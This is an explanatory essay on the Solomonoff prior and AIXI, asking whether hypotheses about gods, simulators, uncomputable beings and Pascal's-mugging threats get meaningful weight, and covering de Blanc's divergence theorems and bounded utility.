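# Can the Solomonoff prior be trusted with hypotheses about superintelligent or supernatural agents?

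## What does the Solomonoff prior assign, and what does it guarantee?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of observations. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses the weighted programs to predict what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest one. They think it solves the problem of induction. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that it fails to deliver the universal method its advocates promise.

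The Solomonoff prior gives weight to every computer program, from those that print a simple pattern to those that compute a whole universe step by step. Such a universe may contain inhabitants with aims of their own, such as gods, civilisations or people who run simulations. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much weight these programs receive. They also disagree about whether the inhabitants could come to steer the predictions, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued, and about whether a predictor that took them seriously would be making a mistake. Much of the dispute depends on how the weights arise.

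### Random bits in, observations out

Any method of prediction needs some initial bias. A forecaster who tries to do without one might treat every sequence of ones and zeros as equally likely. This amounts to treating each bit as a fair coin toss, so even after a million ones in a row, the next bit has a 50% chance of being a one. More generally, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove that if all functions from a finite set of inputs to k possible outputs start out equally likely, then after the function is observed on some inputs, each output still has probability 1/k on every other input. Such results are called No Free Lunch theorems.

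Solomonoff's construction uses coin flips to choose a computer's input rather than its output. The computer is a universal Turing machine, an abstract device that can run any program and can therefore imitate any other computer. In effect, it is a programming language. The version used here reads bits from an input tape in one direction and writes bits to an output tape that it cannot erase. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x when each input bit is chosen by a fair coin flip.

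A particular program of n bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability 2^-n, because n flips all have to come out right. Adding up the programs gives the usual formula:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print x if bits were cut from the end. Otherwise it would count the same program again for every way of adding extra bits to the end. Rathmanner and Hutter reach the formula by counting strings instead of tossing coins. A fraction 2^-n of all strings of some great length begin with a given n-bit program, so treating all long strings equally already favours short programs. One extra bit halves a program's weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth.

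An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter treat M(x) as roughly 2^-K(x), reasoning that the shortest program contributes most of the sum. This is a good rule of thumb, but it isn't quite a theorem. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) points out that no fixed multiple of the shortest program's weight is an upper limit on M(x) for all strings, so the combined weight of longer programs can matter too.

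A hypothesis can be probabilistic. One can also define the prior as a mixture of probability distributions ν, each with weight 2^-K(ν). The two definitions agree to within a constant factor because a program for a probability distribution can read further random bits from the tape and use them to determine each chance outcome.

Prediction then needs only one more step. The probability that the next bit is 1, after the string x, is M(x1) divided by M(x). In practice this means striking out every program whose output conflicts with the data and leaving the relative weights of the survivors alone. (Some programs print x and then fall silent for ever, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. Rescaling them repairs this.)

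### Four programs and a seventh bit

Suppose the observations so far are 010101 and only four programs print this string. The program lengths are invented and far too short to be realistic.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alternates 0 and 1 for ever | 10 | 16/16,384 | 0 |
| B: alternates for six bits, then prints only ones | 12 | 4/16,384 | 1 |
| C: repeats the block 01010100 | 13 | 2/16,384 | 0 |
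| D: computes a small world and prints the signals that one inhabitant sends | 14 | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The weights add up to 23/16,384. Programs A and C, which predict 0, hold 18/23 of that total, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is about 78 per cent. If it is 0, that rules out B and D, and A's share of the weight rises from 70 to 89 per cent.

If the seventh bit is a 1 instead, A and C are eliminated. B then has four fifths of the remaining weight and D has one fifth, up from about 4 per cent. If the eighth bit is a 0, and D's inhabitant had sent a 0, D is the only program left. D's share grew because the other programs were eliminated, while its own weight never changed. The calculation used only D's length and output, so the result would have been the same if D had computed a list of digits with no inhabitant.

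Program B is one of many programs that follow a pattern up to some point and then break it. Such a program needs about as many extra bits as it takes to describe that point. For example, for every number n there is a program that prints n ones and then a zero, and it needs roughly K(n) more bits than the program that prints ones forever, enough to specify n. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the probability of a zero after n ones is 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. A break is a little more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because round numbers have shorter descriptions, but it is very unlikely in both cases.

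### The bound on total error

The main guarantee concerns log loss, which penalizes a prediction by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 10 bits if it was 1/1024, and zero if it was 1. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the losses along a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the sequence's probability.

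Take any rival method of prediction that a computer could carry out, and let P(x) be the probability it gives to x. Let K be the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine behave like the rival. The coin flips spell out that program with probability 2^-K, and from there on the machine prints x with probability P(x). Other programs can only add to this. Therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^-K × P(x)

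and, after taking logarithms and changing signs,

-log₂ M(x) ≤ -log₂ P(x) + K

The total loss of Solomonoff induction never exceeds the rival's by more than K bits, on any sequence of any length. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives this bound. Sterkenburg proves more generally that a weighted mixture's total loss exceeds any member's by at most the negative logarithm of that member's initial weight. The argument therefore does not depend on simplicity as such, though simplicity matters when choosing which members start with a large weight.

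Suppose the rival is a physical theory plus instructions for applying it to the data, which together take 1,000 bits. Over a million predictions, the excess loss averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. If the rival is always certain and always right, Solomonoff induction can give the true outcome a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so all of it could fall on a single prediction that gave the true outcome a probability of 2^-1000.

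Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates the data, the expected squared differences between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, stay below K × ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the complexity of that process. The sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability one. The relevant complexity can also fall sharply as data come in. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one intricate picture, with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound on future error is initially of that order but becomes tiny after the first copy, since a very short program can then repeat the picture.

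The convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since every physical theory in use consists of precise rules, but Sterkenburg regards it as a substantive claim about nature that is hard to evaluate. The log-loss bound avoids this objection because it requires only the rival predictor to be computable and assumes nothing about the data.

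### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a string q, in effect a compiler, that makes U behave like V when placed at the front of U's tape. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) sets out, U's prior therefore gives every string at least 2^-length(q) times the probability that V's prior gives it. This reasoning also proves the invariance theorem, which states that switching machines changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits that does not depend on the object.

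The fixed number can be large. A 100-bit compiler allows the two priors to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. For any string, there is a universal machine that produces it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance, confined to machines built for the purpose. They ask for a "natural" machine, one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, but admit that nobody has agreed on a reference. Ebtekar and colleagues take the problem more seriously, noting that universal priors can distribute their probability in any way over the sequences of a given finite length. They propose giving the machine access to all the information the predictor already has, so that program length is measured relative to what is known. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly suggest prepending existing scientific knowledge to the data.

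Either remedy helps with prediction over a long run of varied data, but does much less to decide between two programs that print the same observations. Their lengths on the chosen machine set the odds between them, and no observation changes those odds until their outputs differ. A claim that a hypothesis about a god or a simulator is twenty bits simpler than its competitor therefore depends on the choice of machine.

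### Uncomputability, running time and the observer's data

No algorithm computes M(x), because knowing what a program contributes requires knowing whether it will ever print x. A program that has run for a billion years without printing x may still print it later. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when it prints x. The total approaches M(x), but nobody can tell at any stage how far it is from M(x).

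A better approximation would not remove the difficulty, by an argument that Sterkenburg adapts from Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives probability one half or less. A computer can produce this sequence, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Hence no computable predictor has Solomonoff induction's guarantee. Two computable substitutes for Solomonoff induction need not even agree with each other in the long run.

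The weights also don't depend on running time. A program that prints its first bit immediately gets the same weight as one of equal length that first runs for 10^100 steps. This matters for hypotheses about agents because the laws and initial state of a universe may take few bits to write down, and the prior doesn't penalise the enormous amount of computation needed to produce stars, life and civilisations from them.

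In the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis is a program that prints one observer's stream of data. If the program computes a universe, it must also contain an output rule that picks out which features of that universe to print, and the bits of this rule count towards the program's length. Only the printed string is compared with the evidence, so the evidence can't distinguish between two programs that describe quite different worlds but always print the same string. The convergence theorems guarantee only accurate forecasts of the data. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, writing that only the predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them.

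### From prediction to action

AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to choosing actions. It weighs all computable environments by a universal prior, updates the weights on its history of actions and observations, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward under that prior. Other agents may still do better in particular environments, and AIXI is as uncomputable as the prior it uses.

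When someone acts on the prior's probabilities, calling the prior safe can mean either that the probabilities follow from the evidence and a defensible starting point, or that acting on them does no harm. The log-loss bound concerns only accuracy, and only for outcomes the predictor observes. An agent never observes what would have followed from actions it did not take. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a universal prior under which any departure from a chosen course of action very probably brings zero reward forever. Unless AIXI expects very little reward from that course, it keeps to it and never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief about the alternatives, even though its forecasts of what it does observe can be excellent throughout.

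Correct probabilities can also cause harm. Publishing a sound forecast that a bank is likely to fail may start a run that ruins its depositors.

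## Does the prior make gods and spirits improbable?

The usual answer is yes. A program that computed a god or a spirit would be very long, so the Solomonoff prior gives it little weight, even though such a being seems a simple explanation because a few words of English can describe it. Most forum debates on the subject start from a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI.

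### A short sentence and a long program

*Occam's Razor* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The explanation is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. One made-up word could replace the whole sentence, but someone would then have to explain the word.

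Yudkowsky thinks the Norse made the same mistake when they blamed lightning on an angry Thor. Anger seems simple to people because they don't see the brain circuits that produce it. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to a person than anger does. But he argues that it is far easier to write a program that simulates those equations than one that simulates an intelligent, emotional mind.

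The second part of Yudkowsky's argument is that mentioning a witch doesn't shorten the description of the data. Someone who tells a friend that a witch caused the sequence 0101010101 still has to send all ten digits, because a witch could have caused any other sequence just as well. Yudkowsky calls her a "useless prologue" to the message.

One reader objected that the kind of witch most people imagine would be more likely to produce a neat pattern than a jumble. Yudkowsky replied that the message would then consist of the accusation, a program for the pattern and any remaining data, and that leaving out the accusation would shorten it. The two agreed that an orderly sequence can favour a witch over pure chance. The simpler hypothesis that some other non-random process produced the order explains the sequence just as well, so the sequence can't favour a witch over that.

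### The law and the spirit in bits

Suppose an instrument has recorded a million bits of readings. A physical law, together with its starting conditions and output rule, takes 1,000 bits to program. It predicts the readings well but not perfectly, and specifying them exactly takes another 50,000 bits. Suppose a program for a mind takes 5,000 bits. These numbers are invented, and 5,000 bits is surely far too low for a human mind.

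A bit of unexplained data lowers a hypothesis's probability as much as an extra bit of program length does, because it halves the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. Adding the two numbers of bits therefore gives each hypothesis a score, and the one with the lowest score is the most probable.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Unexplained data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading is a coin toss | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
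| The physical law | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| A spirit with unspecified wishes | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,005,000 |
| A spirit that wills what the law describes | 6,000 | 50,000 | 56,000 |
| A spirit that likes orderly worlds | 5,100 | 50,700 | 55,800 |

In the last row, 100 bits describe the spirit's taste for order, which gives the actual law a probability of 2^-700. The order-loving spirit beats the coin toss by more than 900,000 bits but loses to the law by 4,800 bits. It would lose even if its taste for order implied the law with no further bits, since the mind alone takes 5,000 bits and the law takes 1,000. A spirit that produces exactly the same events as the law can win only if the program for its mind and wishes is shorter than the program for the law.

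The law and the spirit that wills it predict the same readings forever, so the odds between them stay at 2^5,000 to one in favor of the law. But suppose the spirit sometimes interferes by healing people who pray, and each healing has a one-in-a-million chance under the law. If the spirit's program predicts the healings with near certainty and needs no extra bits to do so, each healing shifts the odds toward the spirit by about 20 bits, and the odds are even after 250 healings. A commenter on Dai (2012), *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, makes the same point in general terms, saying that a kilobit of improbability takes only a kilobit of data to offset.

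The same commenter points out that writing a short program for a god would establish a minimum for the god's prior weight, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. The claim that minds need long programs therefore rests on experience with programming and brains.

### Does familiarity with minds lower the cost?

A commenter on *Occam's Razor* noted that the Norse already knew about people, so any model they made of the world had to include angry agents somewhere. Another commenter defended using the Norse language to measure simplicity, because ordinary languages have short words for things that matter in the speakers' surroundings. A tribe that switched to counting the bits of Turing machine programs, the commenter argued, would have fared badly. On this account, the thunder god was a reasonable guess that later investigation refuted.

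Forum writers have since restated the objection in terms of programs. Once a program has produced data that contain one human brain, adding a second brain should take few extra bits. When a vase is knocked over, nobody favors the wind over a human culprit because brains are complicated. These writers hold that Thor is improbable because he controls lightning directly, which is unlike anything people have observed.

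Their opponents reply that brains arise when short physical laws run for a long time, so physics doesn't need to list them. A neighbour called Bob arises in the same way, so specifying him adds only the bits needed to point him out.

The two sides seem to mean different things by "Thor". In Norse myth, Thor has a father and a mother. If he was born this way inside an existing world, his mind adds little to the length of the program, and most of the added length comes from the exceptions to physical law that he requires. If Thor is instead supposed to explain why electricity works at all, he can't arise from a process that already depends on electricity. The program then has to specify his mind at the start, and Yudkowsky's argument applies in full.

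### Is an unlimited God simple?

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, thinks that God is simpler than any rival explanation of the universe. In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010), he measures simplicity by counting substances, properties and the kinds of each, and by how simple the mathematical relations between them are. For example, if three surviving pages in similar handwriting contain one continuous argument, it is simpler to suppose one author than three who happened to think alike. He argues that theism similarly posits one person to explain why a vast number of particles all behave in the same few ways.

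Any person needs some length of life, some power, some true beliefs and some choice. Swinburne argues that the simplest person has all of these without limit, because people understand "unlimited" more readily than any particular large number. The complicated effects of such a God don't count against the hypothesis, since a simple hypothesis may have complicated consequences.

Program length supports part of Swinburne's view, since it also ignores the complexity of a hypothesis's consequences. A program that prints every whole number is short, whereas a typical thousand-digit number takes about 3,300 bits to specify (though a round number such as 10^100 takes very few). Swinburne and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what to treat as basic. Swinburne treats belief, purpose and power as basic because everyone is familiar with examples of them, while Yudkowsky thinks people overlook their complexity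 because they are familiar.

Swinburne concedes that God would not be simple if knowing everything meant having every true belief inside him as a separate object. He holds instead that believing something is a property too primitive to define. A program has no equivalent and must either store what a being knows or work it out.

A further difficulty is that God's goodness doesn't predict all the data. Swinburne expects a perfectly good God to make creatures who can choose between good and evil, and to give them an orderly universe to live in. But he also thinks that God usually has no single best option. For example, it would have been just as good if Uranus rotated in the same direction as the other planets. A program that predicts which way Uranus rotates therefore needs further information, whether or not it includes God.

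Swinburne argues that a God who foresaw all his own choices would be a very complicated person, because he would need a separate non-rational desire to settle each choice between equally good options. Swinburne avoids this by limiting God's knowledge to the past and to necessary truths, so that the choices remain free. The choices then no longer complicate God's nature, but the data still include the bits that record them.

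Other philosophers have disputed the inference that a god is simple because it is unlimited. Jeremy Gwiazda argued in 2009 that scientists often distrust infinite values. They tend to take the infinite density at the centre of a black hole as a sign that the theory has failed. And if zero is as simple a number as infinity, a god with no power is as simple as an omnipotent one. Swinburne says Gwiazda's criticism helped him formulate his 2010 view of God as a person with zero limits. Miller's *Is theism a simple hypothesis?* (2016) sets out philosophers' objections to the idea that infinite degrees of a property are simpler than very large finite ones.

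Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, objects to counting the properties a hypothesis postulates. Many comparisons depend entirely on this count, and Langtry finds Swinburne's notion of postulating a property deeply problematic. He draws no conclusion about whether theism is simple. Ostrowick (2017), in *Whether God Exists*, concludes that simplicity can't supply the prior probabilities that Swinburne's argument needs.

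The Solomonoff prior supplies numbers once someone has chosen a machine, but they do not measure what Swinburne means by simplicity. In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) says that intrinsic probability depends almost entirely on simplicity, but only for explanatory hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior applies the same rule to every program, including those that nobody would regard as explanations. To apply his argument to the Solomonoff prior, a defender of Swinburne would have to write a short program for a God who produces the observed data, or justify a machine on which minds are basic. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* observes that every language has some bias of this sort, with English favouring agents and Turing machines favouring worlds made of discrete cells.

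### Designers with short programs

Yudkowsky compared Maxwell's equations with an intelligent and emotional mind. One commenter on *Occam's Razor* later pointed out that the comparison might fail without the word "emotional". Evolution and life in small tribes shaped human minds in ways that take many bits to describe. General intelligence might take far fewer. The definition of AIXI fits in a few lines, and a computable variant called AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, is a fairly short program.

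The commenter suggested that if a program for intelligence can be this short, a designer might even start with a higher probability than today's best physical theories, which contain a list of elementary particles. He thought the evidence since then pointed to physics. When questioned, he also granted that the shortest god-programs are probably longer than the shortest physics-programs, though not "enormously" longer.

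Another commenter replied that a mind isn't enough, because the designer must also want the kind of world that we observe. AIXI maximises a reward, but its definition doesn't specify what earns the reward. In the earlier example, the bare law took 1,000 bits. Suppose that a planner takes 300 bits, its goal takes 200, and the goal narrows down the possible laws enough that 300 more bits identify the actual one. The designer hypothesis then takes 800 bits, and the prior favours it over the bare law by a factor of 2^200. If identifying the law takes 600 bits instead, the total is 1,100 and the prior favours the bare law by a factor of 2^100.

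Nobody knows the actual program lengths. The designer hypothesis gets a higher prior than the law alone only if the designer's goal specifies the law in fewer bits than it takes to state the law directly. But then a program that searches for a law meeting the same criterion, without a planner that acts on the world, may be shorter still.

A creator with a complicated mind can also have a short description if it evolved. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that unless a natural process builds the creator, traditional creators are horrendously complex, because the program has to write something like a human mind into the basic laws. But a program could instead specify a universe with very short laws. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so the program can run until life evolves, builds computers and simulates a world like ours. It needs to contain the short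 laws and an output rule that points to the simulation, but not a description of the creators or the world they made.

Theism here becomes a form of the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computation run by someone in another world. Some forum writers object that a simulation must be improbable, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length and a simulation puts one program inside another. But a short program can generate a longer one as it runs, so only the outer program's length lowers the weight.

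However, the output rule must still locate the simulation. Suppose that the outer laws are 20 bits shorter than ours, that the inhabitants control a millionth of their universe, and that they use a millionth of this share to simulate our world. The shorter laws raise the prior probability by a factor of about a million. But a randomly chosen spot in the outer universe has a one in a trillion chance of falling inside the simulation, so locating it takes about 40 bits. The program that produces our world through the simulation is therefore about 20 bits longer than the direct program for our physics. If the outer laws were 60 bits shorter than ours, it would be about 20 bits shorter. The inhabitants also need a way to arrive at our particular physics that takes fewer bits than listing its laws.

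Evidence can distinguish the two programs only if the simulators interfere. The commenter on evolved creators considers three cases. If the simulators never interfere, Solomonoff induction gives no information about whether we live in a simulation. If they have already interfered, the program for our observations is longer than we would expect from the laws alone. If they will interfere for the first time tomorrow, today's odds depend on whether their universe is simpler than ours. Dai lists both the question of a creatorless universe and the simulation argument as open problems.

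### What a particular religion adds

Ostrowick separates restricted theism, which gives God only general properties such as unlimited power and knowledge, from expanded theism, which adds the claims of a particular religion. For example, a religion might claim that an afterlife rewards the righteous, or that the son of God came to earth to die for people's sins. These claims don't follow deductively from the general properties.

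Each such addition lengthens the program. If a trait is one of 1,024 alternatives that are equally easy to describe, it adds 10 bits. Five independent traits of this kind add 50 bits and divide the weight by about 10^15 (though even a weight this small may affect decisions if the being promises an enormous reward). Names, dates and places take especially many bits to specify because little else in the hypothesis helps to predict them. A trait that follows from the designer's goal adds no bits, and Ostrowick allows that some religious claims might follow from the general properties by a probabilistic argument.

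These penalties apply to each particular god. The hypothesis that some designer exists has the combined weight of all programs that contain one, so it can be much more probable than any single religion. It should be compared with the combined weight of all programs that run on impersonal physical laws. A commenter on *Occam's Razor* proposed this comparison and predicted that the natural laws would win "handily", but he gave no calculation.

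### Beings that no program can compute

Swinburne's God knows all necessary truths. One kind of necessary truth concerns whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, which is known as the halting problem. Hence no program can compute everything that Swinburne's God knows. Taken literally, this God doesn't have a very long program in the Solomonoff prior. He has no program at all, and his weight is zero. (Free will doesn't create the same obstacle, since a program can use random bits to stand for free choices.)

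The cryptographer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, uses a story to show why a weight of zero might be a mistake. Aliens claim that some laws of physics are uncomputable and that they can make sealed boxes which solve the halting problem, one query per hour. They give humanity a free sample and offer to sell more. The sample passes every test scientists can think of. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud, and reasons with a universal prior, forbids the purchase. It gives such boxes zero probability and attributes every correct answer to luck. Dai's point is that enough evidence could persuade people, but not this AI, that the aliens' claim is true.

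A broader prior doesn't solve this problem. A prior based on machines with a built-in halting box would still exclude boxes that solve the halting problem for those machines. Dai had earlier proposed measuring an object by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory, which covers far more than programs do. This still gives zero probability to a device that can decide the truth of every statement in set theory. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* he traces the difficulty to Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own statements. So whatever language a prior uses, that language can't describe a being who knows all its truths.

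However, the fraud-prevention AI in Dai's story draws the wrong conclusion from its own prior. A commenter on the 2012 post points out that trusting the box is a computable strategy. If the box says a program never stops, the strategy is to predict that the program will still be running at every later check. If the box says it stops, the strategy is to give it a small chance of stopping at each step. A predicting program can follow these rules without solving the halting problem, because the box's answers are already among its observations.

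Suppose this strategy takes 300 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that the answers are coin tosses, and that each checked answer had an even chance of being right by luck. Each success then doubles the odds in favour of trust. The two hypotheses are equally probable after 300 successes, and after 320 the odds are about a million to one. At one query an hour, 320 queries take about two weeks. Solomonoff induction would then give a high probability to the box passing its next test, even though it gives zero probability to the aliens' account of what the box is.

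A halting box, a device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop, would be hard to verify. Running a program until it stops confirms that it stops, but no amount of waiting confirms that it never will. *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (Finney, 2005) asks how well anyone could test such a box, and considers the possibility that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aliens who had discovered how to solve these problems might be able to build an ordinary computer that passed a great many human tests for a halting box. An observer who gave halting boxes a positive probability could therefore still not be sure of having found one.

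The discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* describes a case that looks harder. The aliens sell a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits, which they claim are the first digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. Any given program can produce only a limited number of these digits. Humanity verifies a few quickly and a few more over the following generations, but on this argument Solomonoff induction keeps giving the next digit only a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

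That is right for a predictor that has never seen the sheet. But if the predictor has seen it, a short program can predict that each newly verified digit will match the one on the sheet. Every match doubles this program's odds relative to a coin toss, as with the box.

The remaining case is a being who recites digits of omega without writing them down in advance. Solomonoff induction would treat the digits as little better than coin tosses, however long the recital went on. The commenter who defended trusting the box thinks this is the best response available, and a human listener cannot compute the digits either.

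Whether the zero probability is a defect therefore depends on what the prior is for. If the goal is to forecast checkable events, some computable hypothesis will fit whatever finite record we have, and when a short rule links a being's answers to later checks, the predictor can learn to rely on those answers. But the prior also rules out a possibility that no evidence has excluded, which matters to someone who wants to know what the box or the god is. Dai asks whether an AI built to approximate Solomonoff induction might do as well as any other agent we could build, yet lack beliefs we would consider correct.

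## Can threats and promises from imagined agents control decisions?

A hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion hardly changes a forecast, but it can change a decision. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. A promise or threat from an imagined god or simulator could therefore control such an agent if it were large enough to outweigh its improbability. Modest threats would also work if the reference machine happened to give them a high prior probability and the agent never risked testing whether they were real.

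### The mugger's arithmetic

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

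*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with a smaller number. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet in exchange for a magical reward the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so when the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, Pascal can expect to gain 100 days by giving up one. He hands over the wallet. By his own account, his utility has no upper limit, he isn't averse to risk, and he values a distant day as much as a near one.

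Yudkowsky thinks 1,000 quadrillion days is too small a promise to show the problem. Earlier in the conversation, Pascal says that the mugger is less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100, and he could have kept lowering the probability as the promises grew. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he would be willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers, which is enough to make the mugger's offer a bad bargain. The Solomonoff prior can assign probabilities low enough to offset much larger promises. If the program behind an offer to save 10^100 lives takes more than about 332 bits, the expected number of lives saved falls below one, since 2^-332 is roughly 10^-100.

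However, the prior probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset the size of numbers produced by repeated exponentiation. Suppose the mugger's universe, powers and motives take a million bits to program and the number 3↑↑↑3 takes 200 more. The probability is then about 10^-301,090, but 3↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by this probability makes no noticeable difference. More generally, a number n can have a complexity K(n) far smaller than log₂ n, which makes n × 2^-K(n) enormous.

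This happens because the prior penalises the length of a program but not the computation needed to simulate all those people. Yudkowsky considered also penalising running time and memory. He called this a hack that solves the problem but may not be true, because it would also favour a universe in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

Some readers replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. A similar reply works fairly well against Pascal's original wager, where different gods offer infinite rewards for opposite behaviour and one can argue that the infinities cancel. With finite numbers, the reply works only if the two probabilities match almost perfectly. If the chance that paying saves 3↑↑↑3 people exceeds the chance that it kills them by only 10^-1,000,000, the difference still outweighs everything else the agent cares about. The mugger's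 words are also some evidence that paying would save people, because people do what they say more often than they do the exact opposite. Others would refuse on the principle that giving in to threats invites more of them, but this principle doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who makes a promise.

### Sums that do not converge

The problem arises even without a mugger. For every action, including crossing the road, there are programs in which it saves or kills 3↑↑↑3 people, and an agent that calculates expected utility has to include them all. In a forecast, the total converges because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above one, so each contributes at most its own weight. Utilities have no such limit, and the contributions of longer and longer programs may keep growing.

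Peter de Blanc, a mathematician with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the problem in 2006, proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that submits a number to an unknown function and values the number that comes back. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the finitely many results it has seen so far.
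- A computer can calculate, from the text of the program for any such function, a positive number that the function's probability never falls below.
- Some unbounded computable function never exceeds the absolute size of the agent's utility.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every input the agent hasn't yet tried does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, meaning that utility always stays between two fixed limits.

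The Solomonoff prior meets the condition on probabilities, since any program of n bits gives its hypothesis a weight of at least 2^-n.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as AIXI does. Every computable environment must again have a positive probability with a computable lower limit. Utility must depend only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions, and it must be "computably unbounded", which means that a program can certify a minimum utility for all sequences that share a finite beginning, with no limit on how high these minimums can go. If utility is computably unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also computably unbounded below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

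The proof relies on B(n), a relative of the busy beaver numbers defined as the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before it stops. B(n) eventually exceeds every computable function f, because a program that prints f(n) + 1 needs only the code for f and a description of n. Together these take fewer than n bits once n is large, so B(n) must be at least f(n) + 1.

Adding some code to the program that prints B(n) turns it into an environment. The environment first reproduces everything the agent has seen, then searches for a sequence of perceptions with a certified utility of at least B(n) and outputs it. The added code has some fixed length c, so the environment has a probability of at least 2^-(n+c). Since 2^(n+c) is a computable function of n, B(n) exceeds it for all large n, and probability times utility is then greater than one. The sum contains infinitely many such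 terms, so it can't converge.

The environments in this proof ignore what the agent does, so they provide no reason to prefer one action to another. Dropping them and comparing actions only where they make a difference doesn't solve the problem, because adding a few bits to each environment's program can make it produce its utility only if the agent hands over five dollars, or only if it refuses. The difference in expected utility between the two actions then has infinitely many huge terms, both positive and negative.

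De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem. The agent could care about the world instead of its perceptions, its utility could be uncomputable, it could consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility could be bounded. He thinks the paper's most questionable assumption is that only perceptions matter, which he compares to caring about seeing your family but not about the family itself. Without that assumption the theorem doesn't apply, but the sums might still diverge. He calls bounded utility perhaps the simplest remedy.

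### Bounded utility and discounting

Standard AIXI already has bounded utility. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the weights on rewards at successive times have a finite sum, so after rescaling, every future is worth between 0 and 1. If the mugger's story has a probability of 10^-301,090, it can change the expected value of any action by at most that amount.

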